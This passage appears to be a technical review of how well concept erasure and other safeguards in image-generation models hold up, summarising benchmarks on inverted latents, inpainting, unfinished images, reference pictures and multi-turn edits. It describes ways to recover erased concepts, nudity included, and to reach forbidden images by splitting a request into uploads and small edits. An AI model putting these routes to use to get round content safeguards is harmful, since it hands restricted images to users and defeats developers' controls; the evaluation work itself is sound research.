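The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) applies this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten everyday classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. Its developers used the unedited model to generate 150 reference pictures per class, then tested models from which the erasure methods ESD, UCE or Receler had removed the class. They measured the Concept Reproduction Rate (CRR), the share of output images in which a detector, here GroundingDINO, finds the erased concept.

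Erasure worked well on text prompts, lowering CRR from 96.1 percent in the unedited model to 26.5 percent with ESD, 18.5 percent with UCE and 15.0 percent with Receler. It worked much less well when generation began from inverted latents with an empty prompt. CRR was 92.9 percent with ESD, 94.9 percent with UCE and 94.4 percent with Receler if the erased model had computed the latents itself, and 57.3, 95.2 and 79.0 percent, respectively, if an unedited model had computed them.

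| What the erased model receives | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Names the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding fitted on the standard model | Contains the embedding | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding fitted on the erased model | Contains the embedding | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from the standard model | Empty | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| | "image" | 40.7 | 58.9 | 44.8 |
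| | "object" | 53.1 | 36.9 | 54.4 |
| | Names the concept | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Latent from the erased model | Empty | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| | "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| | "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| | Names the concept | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |

*CRR in percent, averaged over ten classes.*

The benchmark includes no CRR for the unedited model on inverted latents, so we can't tell how much the training lowered CRR. We can estimate a ceiling of about 96, the score of a model that returned every picture unchanged, because the detector found the right object in 96.1 percent of the reference pictures. All three erased models scored within four points of that ceiling when each did its own inversion.

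UCE's two results with an empty prompt differ by at most two pictures out of 150 in every class. This fits the mathematics of UCE. The edit presumably hardly affects the vectors of an empty prompt, so the UCE model and the standard model should process the same latent in nearly the same way.

ESD's 57.3 percent is harder to interpret. Text-side training may have partly transferred, changing what the denoiser does with a picture of an airplane even when no text mentions one. Or the models may be mismatched, because the standard model computed each latent for its own denoiser, and a substantially altered denoiser may fail to rebuild the picture whatever it shows. Giving a model with airplanes erased the latents of dogs and checking whether the dogs came back could separate the two explanations, but *M-ErasureBench* has no such test. It did test latents from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative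 of 1.4. ESD's CRR was then 89.9 percent, which makes dependable transfer look less likely. The same change lowered UCE's CRR to 78.1 percent, so the choice of model that computes the latent can matter as much as the erasure method.

### What a word in the prompt changes

Naming the erased object gives a lower CRR than an empty prompt in every case. With latents from the erased model, naming the object lowered ESD's rate from 92.9 to 57.5 percent and Receler's from 94.4 to 59.7 percent. The name probably triggers the suppression, since both methods were trained with it. With an empty prompt, the latent still carries the airliner, but no word triggers the suppression. If so, the suppression acts on how the model turns words into a picture and leaves its handling of the picture itself mostly unchanged.

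But neutral words also lower CRR. With latents from the erased models, the prompt "image" reduced all three rates by 17 to 22 points, and "object" reduced ESD's rate slightly more than the concept's own name did. Classifier-free guidance, set to $\alpha = 7.5$ in this benchmark, probably explains much of this. It amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. An empty prompt creates no difference, so generation can retrace the inversion, but any word pushes it off that path.

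A larger drop in CRR than neutral words cause would be better evidence of suppression. With latents from the standard model, the name lowered CRR by an extra 1.2 points for ESD, 2.2 for UCE and 16.8 for Receler, compared with the more effective neutral word. With latents from the erased models, "object" lowered CRR more than the name did for all three methods. Only Receler therefore shows a clear response to the name itself, and only with latents from the standard model.

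UCE has one odd result with the concept named. Its CRR is 91.2 percent when the erased model does the inversion, but only 34.7 percent when the standard model does. *M-ErasureBench* doesn't explain the difference or say which harmless replacement it used for the name, so the explanation here is a guess. If the replacement was close to an empty text, naming the airplane would be nearly the same as leaving the prompt empty, and guidance would again have almost no difference to exaggerate. The standard model still responds strongly to the word, so its latents would fit the UCE model badly when the prompt contains the name. UCE's low rate with those latents would then come from a mismatch between the two models rather than from active removal of the airplane.

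The reference image can also weaken suppression when the prompt names the concept. The text-only tests start from random noise. Starting from the standard model's latents instead raised CRR by 13 points for ESD and Receler and by 16 for UCE.

### Pictures turned into words

A learned embedding is a vector fitted to a reference picture and used in place of a word. Generation still starts from random noise, so the picture can influence the output only through this vector. An inverted latent, used in place of that noise, has 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and can preserve the layout of a whole scene.

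*M-ErasureBench* reports that fitting the embeddings on the erased models gave a CRR of 91.1 percent for ESD, 90.4 percent for UCE and 56.0 percent for Receler. This fitting searches for any vector that still makes the model draw an erased object, such as an airplane. Its success is good evidence that the ESD and UCE models kept most of their ability to draw those objects. Receler's figure is an average of rates that range from 18.0 percent for birds to 92.0 percent for dogs.

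Embeddings fitted on the standard model were much less effective, with CRRs of 41.2, 35.7 and 12.4 percent. Receler's 12.4 percent is slightly below its 15.0 percent on ordinary text, perhaps because its adversarial training already covers vectors like these. In this case text-side training holds on an input derived from pictures, probably because the input still arrives through the text route.

### Rebuilding a picture without knowing what it shows

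High CRR on inverted latents could mean only that the denoiser passes the picture through. DDIM's rule for one step of generation shows how this could happen:

$$x_{t-1} = r_t\,x_t + s_t\,\epsilon(x_t), \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The noise schedule fixes both $r_t$ and $s_t$. Inversion solves for the $x_t$ that leads to a known $x_{t-1}$. If it finds an exact solution at every step, generation from the final latent must reproduce the original picture. This holds even if the denoiser $\epsilon$ is inaccurate.

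If the denoiser always predicts zero noise, each generation step just multiplies the latent by $r_t$. Over all 1,000 steps, these factors multiply to $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{1000}}$, or about $1/0.068$. Inversion divides by the same amount, so the inverted latent is the airliner at 6.8 percent of its strength. Generation scales it back up and returns the airliner perfectly, even though this denoiser has learned nothing.

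Real denoisers don't behave like this, and inversion is only approximate in practice. But the example shows why rebuilding a picture doesn't prove that a model has retained a concept.

### Likely latents and control photographs

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, add a condition: the latent should be one that the model could plausibly have drawn at random. Ordinary generation starts from a latent $z$ whose $k = 16{,}384$ numbers come from a standard normal distribution. Its negative log-likelihood is

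$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2.$$

Random latents score close to 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The faint airliner from the zero-noise example would score about 15,100, which is about 90 standard deviations lower, so this test would detect it.

As a control, Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset that did not show the erased concept. They measured how far the scores for each set of pictures were from those of random latents, then divided the distance for the erased concept by the distance for the controls. If erasure had made the concept much less likely, the ratio should be high. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the highest ratio was about 2.5, for ESD and parachutes. The researchers conclude that the concepts persist in the erased models and that complete erasure may be intractable.

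Results from the unedited model make that conclusion less secure. Its ratio for parachutes was 2.17, not far below ESD's. For churches the ratio was 2.00 with ESD and 2.06 without any erasure, and a classifier recognised a church in 96 percent of the rebuilt pictures either way. Either erasure removed very little, or the test is insensitive to what it removed. The results for tench, a freshwater fish, point to the second possibility. Seven erased models and the unedited one all rebuilt the tench pictures with the same average fidelity, 31.41 decibels. This suggests that the figure reflects something the models share, such as the autoencoder, more than how well each can generate tench.

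The likelihood also depends only on the latent's length. If the latent of an airliner photograph were scaled to the length of a typical random latent, it would score as ordinary, even though it would still contain the airliner. Rusanovsky and colleagues recognise a related problem, which is that a latent of all zeros has the highest possible likelihood but generates a poor picture. They therefore use relative distances, but these still depend only on length.

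They also cut an image of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The model reconstructed the scrambled image at 15 decibels and an intact church at about 26. The scrambled image's latent scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations from the typical value, compared with about two for the intact church. Inversion therefore doesn't reproduce every input equally well, which counts against the simplest version of the copying objection. But this is a single picture, and the difference may show only that the model handles natural images better than scrambled ones.

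### An untrained network as a control

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the copying objection more directly by inverting pictures with a denoiser that had the right architecture but random, untrained weights. With plain DDIM inversion, automatic classifiers still found Van Gogh's style in 48 percent of cases and a celebrity's face in 86 percent. The team's earlier method, which inverts more accurately, raised these false-positive rates to 60 and 88 percent. We would expect this from the zero-noise example, because more accurate inversion can produce a better copy even from an untrained network.

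To exclude such cases, they check the latent's length at each step. If a latent were the picture's latent $z_0$ mixed with as much random noise as the schedule prescribes, its squared length would average

$$\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)k.$$

The zero-noise denoiser supplies only the first term. In the untrained network, the length of the latents also fell far below the expected value, but in ordinary Stable Diffusion it followed the expected course reasonably well. Xiang and colleagues therefore penalise latents that are much too short. With this penalty, the untrained network's recovery rate dropped to zero for both the style and the face.

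The models still generated the concepts that had been erased from them. Averaged over eight erasure methods, the recovery rate was 89.5 percent for churches, 88.5 percent for parachutes, 79.3 percent for garbage trucks and 75.0 percent for tench. For the unedited model, Rusanovsky and colleagues report 96, 96, 82 and 78 percent, respectively, using target pictures made by the same earlier recipe. The inversion methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that erasure lowered the rates only a little.

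Defences against adversarial text offered little protection against inverted latents. STEREO held the success rate of every text-based attack on these four objects to 10 percent or less. A learned embedding recovered tench in only 2 percent of cases, but inverted latents recovered it in 66 percent. In a separate test on PixArt, a newer model built on a transformer, Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while 42 of 50 inverted latents produced one.

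This is stronger evidence than earlier inversion results, but it doesn't settle whether the models retained the concepts. The penalty targets the symptom that the untrained network displayed, so the zero rate partly results from the design. The penalty also measures only length, so the rescaled airliner would pass. An untrained network is also easy to exclude. A harder control would be a model that draws buildings, animals and landscapes well but was trained without images of airplanes, because general knowledge of surfaces and skies might be enough to rebuild an airliner from a suitable latent. Neither inversion study includes such a model.

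Xiang and colleagues also examined activity inside models that had concepts erased with ESD. The starting latents for four concepts showed little grouping, but the activity they produced formed a separate cluster for each concept. They interpreted this as consistent with the models retaining representations of the erased concepts. However, each concept's latents went through a different erased model, so differences between the four models could also have separated the clusters.

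### Restoring a concept without supplying a picture

Supplying no picture also avoids the copying problem. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They compared matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, and identified features whose response to the cat weakened after erasure. They then added a fixed pattern of these features to the erased model's activity while it generated new scenes. The pattern was the same for every scene and random seed, so it couldn't carry the layout of a particular picture.

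The study covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations were suitable for testing. By the study's detector-based criterion, the erased concept returned in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos. In the UCE model, the detector found a cat in 76 percent of test images, compared with none when the researchers added randomly chosen features. Patterns made for the wrong concept succeeded in only about 4 percent of cases on average, so a general disturbance of the model doesn't explain the result.

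How often a concept returned also depended on which weights were edited. Cats returned in 74 percent of images with ESD-x but only 10 percent with ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention. Bicycles still returned in every ESD-u test image, but the pattern often displaced the person described in the prompt.

Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They tested each combination in two configurations and counted the better one, and earlier results on the test scenes had influenced some of their choices. When they fixed the pattern in advance and generated new images, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images from the UCE model and in none of 48 controls. This difference is below the 20-point margin they had required for recovery. In a pilot on the newer model FLUX.1-schnell, with a dog breed as the concept, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images and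 8 of 48 controls. The detector sometimes counted cat fur alone as a cat, so three people also judged a sample from the UCE model. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

The added pattern itself supplies information, because it comes from the original model's responses. It can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The erased model can evidently turn the pattern into something like a cat, but that doesn't establish how much information about cats it retains without the pattern, and Shi and colleagues leave the question open.

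### Retained knowledge or copied input

UCE and Receler leave most or all of the original weights untouched, so whatever those weights encoded about airplanes is still there. In many cases this is enough to generate the erased objects, since the UCE model produced them from random noise when given learned embeddings. These embeddings are also better evidence than inverted latents that ESD leaves a model able to generate erased objects, because a single fitted vector cannot carry a picture through almost unchanged.

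Inverted latents are more informative about when the suppression acts. For someone asking whether text-side training will remove an airliner from a picture, a CRR above 90 percent with an empty prompt is a failure, whether the model reproduced the airliner from its training or copied it from the reference image. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

### How far these results reach

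Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. The transformer test covers one object and one erasure method, and the FLUX pilot did not start generation from an image. None of these experiments tests token-based editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext or unified multimodal models.

The target pictures also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model's own pictures may be easier to invert than a user's photograph, which can have unfamiliar lighting, clutter or camera effects, so recovery rates on real uploads could be lower. *M-ErasureBench* uses only harmless objects, so its results are easy to check but provide little evidence about categories that developers restrict more tightly. The other three studies include nudity, which was recovered about as often as objects.

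The main limitation of these results is the access to the model that the experiments require. Inverting a picture with the erased model, or fitting an embedding on it, requires that model's weights. *M-ErasureBench* describes its tests with a standard model as black-box because they compute the latent without the erased model's weights. But they still require an unedited model with the same architecture and a way to feed the resulting latent or embedding into the erased one. A typical hosted service accepts photographs and words, computes its own internal representation of the upload, and may filter both the upload and the result. A CRR of 95 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often such a service would return an unwanted concept. People who download an open model, however, have all the access these experiments need.

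## Experiments with masked images, unfinished images, sketches and reference adapters

A user needs a model's weights to invert a picture, but only a picture and a mask to use an inpainting tool. Lu and colleagues used masked pictures to test the seven erasure methods they compared. They also had each erased model finish pictures that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had started. The study covered ten objects, including airliners, churches, golf balls and parachutes, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

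### Filling a hole in the picture

For the inpainting test, the researchers generated pictures 512 pixels square with Stable Diffusion 1.4, covered a 225-pixel square in the centre of each one, and had the erased model fill it. For the filled area only, they computed a CLIP score, which measures how closely a picture matches a phrase such as "a picture of a garbage truck". They also ran an image classifier on the whole picture and counted how often its top prediction was the erased object. The CLIP scores are averages over all 13 concepts, while the classifier's figures cover only the ten objects.

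Erasure looks much less effective when measured on the whole picture than inside the mask. Inside the mask, the unedited model had a CLIP score of 29.5, and the erased models ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE. On the whole picture, recognition fell only from 77.7 percent to between 61.7 and 69.1 percent. The model edited by gradient ascent drew a recognisable object for only 0.6 percent of text prompts that named it, but the classifier recognised the object in 61.7 percent of the pictures this model filled in.

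Most of that 61.7 percent probably comes from the visible part of the original picture, since the mask covers only $225^2/512^2$, or 19.3 percent, of the area. Lu and colleagues could have measured this effect by classifying the pictures with the hole left blank, but they report no such control. If the classifier had recognised 60 percent of those pictures, gradient ascent would have added 1.7 points, UCE 9.1 and the unedited model 17.7. These gains would differ far more, proportionally, than the raw percentages do.

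The CLIP score avoids this problem, but it doesn't fall to zero when the object is absent. On text prompts, where the classifier found the erased object in at most 4.4 percent of pictures, the erased models still scored between 19.6 and 24.3. Gradient ascent scored highest, perhaps because it tends to replace a concept with something similar. So it makes more sense to compare each method's score inside the mask with its own score on text prompts.

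By that comparison, the visible surroundings raised the score by 5.7 points for ESD-x, 5.1 for RECE and 4.5 for UCE. RECE extends UCE's approach by repeatedly finding text vectors that bring the concept back and editing those too. The rise was about 3 points for STEREO, ESD-u and the task-vector method, and 0.5 for gradient ascent. The three methods that edit only cross-attention had the largest rises, as we would expect if the surroundings influence the hole through other layers. The order within each group means little, because the scores have standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. The comparison is also between a cropped area and whole pictures, although the unedited model scored almost the same on both, at 29.5 and 30.2.

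These averages mix easy and hard cases. The masked square spans 44 percent of the picture's width, so it could hide a golf ball and leave only grass, and the model would have to draw the ball from the prompt and the setting. A church would usually extend well beyond the square, so the model would only have to continue its walls. Lu and colleagues do not report separate inpainting results for each object, so we can't tell how much of the erased object must be visible for a model to complete the rest.

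The prompt also matters. Lu and colleagues describe the concepts as recoverable "using the original prompt", which suggests that the prompt named the concept. In the experiments with inverted latents, naming the concept gave a lower reproduction rate than an empty prompt. A user who masks part of an airliner and asks only for "a sunny day" might therefore see less suppression than these figures show, but the study doesn't test that case.

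Lu and colleagues built their inpainting software on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and don't explain how they combined it with the erased models, which derive from version 1.4. The differences between methods show that the edits affected the results, but a dedicated inpainting model with its own weights might behave differently.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

In the second test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest, turning a very noisy latent into an airliner or something else. No finished part of the original picture survives unchanged, so classifying the whole picture is a fair measure.

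The noising formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the picture exists by then. Fifty evenly spaced steps cover the full schedule, counting down from 1,000, so the first ten end near step 800. The picture's weight is about 0.12 after five steps and 0.19 after ten, compared with 0.53 halfway through the schedule. Averaging over an 8-by-8 patch of the latent reduces the noise to about 0.12, so the broad layout is about as strong as the noise after five steps and about one and a half times as strong after ten. The estimate treats an unfinished picture as a finished one with noise added, which is only approximately right.

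| Method | Text prompt | Original ran 5 steps | Original ran 10 steps | Masked square filled | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | — | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | — |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
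| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

*Percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the object. In the last column, higher is better. Source: Lu and colleagues.*

On text prompts, all seven methods look successful, and only 4.4 points separate the best from the worst. When the models complete an image left unfinished after ten steps, the gap is 59 points. In that test, the UCE model produced a recognisable object in 62.1 percent of cases, about four-fifths of the unedited model's rate. In one example, five steps were enough for it to bring back Van Gogh's style.

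The methods' scores on text prompts also don't predict how they rank on unfinished images. ESD-u did slightly better than the task-vector method on text prompts (1.0 percent against 2.2 percent), but it completed the erased object six times as often when the original model had run the first ten steps. STEREO had a perfect score on text prompts but completed the object in 21.2 percent of pictures after ten steps. After five steps its rate was only 3.2 percent, so the increase comes from something the original model settled between the fifth and tenth steps. That could be the object's outline, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

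A test with one kind of visual input also can't replace a test with another. ESD-u and the task-vector method gained about the same from the surroundings of a masked square, 3.0 and 2.8 points on the CLIP score. But when given unfinished pictures, ESD-u completed the erased object in 36.9 percent of them and the task-vector method in 6.1 percent. A mask gives the model sharp surroundings at every step, while an unfinished picture gives it a faint layout only once. A developer who tested the task-vector method only with unfinished pictures would miss that it could still fill in a masked *Starry Night*.

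Ordinary users don't give a service unfinished latents from another model, but an uploaded photograph with noise added is a similar input. At the halfway point, the noised photograph retains much more of the picture than these latents do. UCE's result is therefore a reason for concern about image-to-image use, although the experiment did not test it directly.

Lu and colleagues do not report how well the erased models finish pictures of other things. A low rate might therefore mean only that the edited model handles another model's latents badly, as might also be true of ESD's results on inverted latents. This matters most for gradient ascent, STEREO and the task-vector method, which all did visible damage elsewhere.

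### The cost to other concepts

To measure that damage, Lu and colleagues used each erased model to generate ten pictures of each of the 12 concepts they had not erased from it. The table gives no figure for the unedited model on this test, but its 78.0 percent on the completion test is a reasonable reference point, since that test covers the same ten objects. Against that figure, UCE lost about 3 points, the task-vector method 18, STEREO 25 and gradient ascent 26. The methods that did best on unfinished pictures mostly did the most damage.

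General damage alone doesn't explain the low completion rates, because both edits lowered the rate far more for the erased concept than for other concepts. After gradient ascent, the completion rate was about two-thirds of the reference rate for other concepts but only 4 percent of it for the erased concept. After STEREO, it was also about two-thirds for other concepts, and 27 percent for the erased one.

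The trade-off is not strict, however. The task-vector method damaged other concepts less than STEREO did and also finished the erased object less often, so STEREO's greater damage brought no benefit on this test. STEREO did better on text prompts and inside the mask. Each method was also tested at only one strength. For gradient ascent, the researchers kept the training short to limit the damage, and they shortened it further for garbage trucks and English springer spaniels. Longer training would presumably have lowered both of its figures.

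Doing poorly at completing images doesn't prove that a model has lost the concept, either. In the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues added a test that steers each step of generation with a small classifier trained to recognise the concept in latents. They report that this test revealed traces of concepts even in models that had withstood the other tests. But the classifier itself supplies information about the concept, as do the feature patterns that Shi and colleagues added.

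Varying the protection within a single method gives a cleaner view of the trade-off. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced an add-on called SPM, for "semi-permeable membrane". It leaves the original weights $W$ in place and adds a correction to each layer it modifies:

$$y = Wx + \gamma\,(v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x)\,v_{\text{sig}}.$$

The vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the correction that suppresses the concept, $v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x$ scales it according to the layer's input, and $\gamma$ sets its overall strength. To protect other concepts, SPM uses a penalty during training that keeps the model's response to other text vectors close to the original. During generation, it also sets $\gamma$ based on the prompt, so that the correction weakens when the prompt has little to do with the erased concept.

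When Mickey Mouse was erased without either protection, pictures of Snoopy differed from the original model's by an FID of 103.5. With both protections, the FID fell to 31.3. But the share of Mickey prompts whose images CLIP scored as closer to an empty prompt than to Mickey also fell, from 78.9 to 13.5 percent. By that measure, the protections greatly weakened the erasure. Lyu and colleagues argue that the measure exaggerates this loss, because in their examples the main figure is no longer Mickey with or without the protections, and the images differ mostly in the background. Their argument is plausible but based on selected pictures.

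They also found that a general quality score can miss damage to particular concepts. When ESD erased Snoopy, FID on ordinary photo captions rose only from 13.24 to 13.68. Yet pictures of Mickey differed from the original model's by 129.1, and pictures of legislators, an unrelated concept, by 55.2. For SPM the figures were 28.4 and 7.4. ESD suppressed Snoopy more thoroughly, so here too the more thorough method did more damage to other concepts. Raising SPM's erasure setting twentyfold, however, made the erasure stronger and increased these side effects only slightly.

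The way SPM limits side effects could be a weakness with uploaded pictures. Its strength is the larger of two numbers, both computed from the prompt $p$ and the erased concept $c$:

$$\gamma = \max\!\left(\cos(c, p),\; \frac{|T(c)\cap T(p)|}{|T(c)|}\right).$$

The first number compares the text vectors of the name and the whole prompt. The second is the share of the name's tokens, $T(c)$, that also occur in the prompt. For a long description of a night sky that ends "in the style of Van Gogh", the first number is only 0.46, but the second is 1, so the correction acts at full strength. If a user uploads a Van Gogh painting and writes only "add a boat", the second number is zero and nothing in the formula depends on the painting. Lyu and colleagues tested many text prompts and several versions of Stable Diffusion, but report no tests with uploaded images.

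### Reference pictures of objects and styles

The closest measurement for reference images covers safeguards that act during generation, not safety training. In *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing*, Dong, Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards on Kosmos-G, a model that accepts pictures within its prompt. Kosmos-G replaces Stable Diffusion's text encoder with a multimodal language model, which turns each reference picture into 64 vectors. These vectors enter the denoiser through the same cross-attention layers as words.

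For objects, the researchers combined a portrait with a picture of an object, such as a chainsaw, and asked for an image of the person with the object. They used 500 reference pictures for each of ten objects and counted how often a classifier recognised the object in the result. For styles, they took 158 pictures of simple subjects and asked for each in the style of a reference picture. The reference styles were Disney, pencil sketch, Picasso and Van Gogh.

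| Safeguard | Objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 33 |
| Prompt asks for the result "without" the concept | 37 | 47 |
| SLD | 22 | 25 |
| ProtoRe | 2 | 14 |
| CRE | 0 | 2 |

*Average percentages from Dong and colleagues, rounded. The style figures average two classifiers.*

SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) and ProtoRe both take a written description of the unwanted concept. At each step, SLD pushes the predicted noise away from what that description would produce, while ProtoRe suppresses matching features in the attention layers. CRE, the researchers' own method, works from example pictures and first uses a trained detector to check the reference image, so its results don't show whether a safeguard specified in words also works on pictures.

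SLD reduced object transfer by a little more than a third, but its effect varied widely between objects. Recognition of chainsaws fell from 50.6 to 18.4 percent, while recognition of churches fell only from 96.6 to 95.6 percent. A low rate is also weak evidence that a safeguard works if the model rarely reproduced the object without one. Kosmos-G, for example, produced a recognisable cassette player in only 5.2 percent of cases with no safeguard.

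ProtoRe's result suggests that a safeguard specified in words can also work on pictures. It reduced the rates for eight of the ten objects to zero or almost zero, for parachutes to 0.8 percent and for churches to 15.6 percent. Kosmos-G's architecture may help, because it is designed to put pictures and words into a common set of vectors, which then pass through the same layers. A safeguard that detects the word "parachute" in those vectors may also detect a picture of one. IP-Adapter gives pictures their own attention matrices, so the result might not extend to it.

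Styles were harder to suppress, but Disney's accounts for most of ProtoRe's failures. The two classifiers still detected it in 47.6 and 29.6 percent of ProtoRe's results, compared with an average of about 6 percent for the other three styles. Dong and colleagues nevertheless take the weaker results as evidence that text descriptions are inadequate when users supply pictures. The classifiers also detected one of the four styles in 4 to 5 percent of the original, unstylised pictures, so the smallest differences in the table may be classification errors. ProtoRe suppressed some styles less well when all four were named at once. For Van Gogh, one classifier's detection rate rose from 2.8 to 8.2 percent.

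Asking for a picture "without Van Gogh style" raised recognition of that style from 44 to 60 percent with both classifiers. Dong and colleagues suggest that the encoder has difficulty interpreting "without". If so, the name may have added to the reference picture's influence.

These experiments don't strictly measure whether safety training on text prompts transfers to image inputs. The researchers did not fine-tune the generator for safety, and they report no rate for text prompts asking for the same objects or styles. They tested two methods on the I2P text prompts, where an average of 19 percent of results were inappropriate with SLD and 9 percent with ProtoRe. But I2P covers categories such as violence and harassment, so those figures can't serve as a text-only comparison for chainsaws or Van Gogh's style.

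### Sketches and separate adapters

There seem to be few published measurements of erased models given ControlNet sketches, depth maps or IP-Adapter references. None of the experiments described so far reports both a text-only rate and a rate for any of these inputs. Dong and colleagues tested Kosmos-G with reference pictures, but that model uses the same encoder for pictures and text, and it had no erasure training. It is therefore an open question whether a model edited with ESD, UCE or Receler still draws an airliner when given its outline, or copies one from an IP-Adapter reference.

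Even the evidence on masks comes from a study that used only square masks of one size on generated pictures. It did not test real photographs, irregular masks or prompts that leave out the concept's name.

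## Benchmarks that seek the same harmful result by text and by image

Outsiders can compare how a commercial image service responds to text and picture requests for the same result, even though they can't examine its weights. *UniSAFE*, a benchmark published by Lee, Cho and colleagues in March 2026, uses this approach.

### One target, four requests

Lee and colleagues divide unwanted pictures into 15 types, including forged documents, misuse of brands and graphic violence. For each type they chose 20 short phrases naming what makes a picture unacceptable. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each phrase in an ordinary scene, which gave a full description of a target picture. Each target then became four requests: a text prompt, an edit of one picture, a combination of two pictures and a conversation of four turns. Expert reviewers checked that each request could plausibly lead to its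 target. The benchmark has 781 image targets. (One table in the paper adds up to 862, but only 781 fits the stated total of 6,802 requests, which includes three tasks with written answers.)

Suppose a developer forbids pictures of airliners on beaches but allows pictures of airliners and beaches separately. A user could request the forbidden scene in four ways. With a text prompt, the user describes the scene directly. With an edit, the user uploads a picture of an airliner at an airport and asks for a seaside setting. With a combination, the user supplies a picture of an airliner and a picture of a beach and asks the model to merge them. In a conversation, the user starts with a text prompt for an empty beach and adds the rest in three small edits.

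Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each judge whether a result is harmful and rate its risk as 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless picture, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. The attack success rate (ASR) averages the three verdicts and gives each category of harm equal weight.

Three people also rated a sample of the results, and their ratings correlated with the judges' at r = 0.962. The correlation is based on 20 averages, one for each combination of system and task, and nine of these are for written answers. This is good evidence that the judges rank systems and tasks much as people do, but it doesn't show how often the judges are right about a single picture.

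### Opposite patterns in commercial and open models

| System | Text prompt | Edit | Two pictures combined | Multi-turn edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 (+2.6) | 34.8 (+8.4) | 31.3 (+4.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 (+7.6) | 43.5 (−0.5) | 53.9 (+9.9) |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 (−15.7) | — | 53.9 (−19.2) |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 (−11.8) | — | 60.2 (−6.6) |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 (−10.9) | 26.1 (−29.7) | 17.4 (−38.4) |
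| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 (−2.4) | 28.2 (−14.4) | 19.4 (−23.2) |

*ASR in percent, with the difference from the text prompt in points. Dashes mark tasks that a model does not support. Source: Lee and colleagues.*

In most cases, the two commercial systems produced harmful pictures more often when the request included a picture or a series of edits. In contrast, all eight open models that could both generate and edit images had attack success rates 2.4 to 24.3 points lower on edits than on text prompts.

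GPT-5's increase on simple edits is too small to rely on. If the 781 outcomes for each task were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.6. Scores from one of the three judges also show no increase. Gemini's increase on edits is more reliable, since it appears in all three judges' scores and ranges from 5.3 to 10.1 points. GPT-5's increase on combined pictures is also more reliable, although its size ranges from 3.8 to 14.1 points depending on the judge.

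The paper's summary of the commercial results is stronger than its table supports. Lee and colleagues write that combinations and multi-turn edits lead to "markedly higher" ASR and risk ratings than conventional tasks such as text-to-image. But Gemini's ASR is half a point lower on combinations than on text prompts. One judge found a fall of 6.7 points, another a fall of 0.3 and the third a rise of 5.5. Gemini's average risk rating rose from 1.32 to 1.62, and the human ratings rose by a similar amount. However, a harmless picture scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, so the average can rise without any increase in harmful pictures.

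These results apply to the specific versions tested. The Gemini images came from Gemini-2.5-flash-image, also known as Nano Banana. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 through its general API and don't name a separate image model behind it. Google introduced a successor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, in 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer image tools. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 don't separate out uploads, so they aren't enough to tell whether the gap has closed.

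### Blocks by the service

On image tasks, Lee and colleagues recorded only system-level refusals from the two commercial systems, and no written ones. The study identified written refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of a reply, so if a model silently returned no picture, the study would presumably count that as a system-level refusal. Even so, the results don't directly measure any safety that the generators gained from training.

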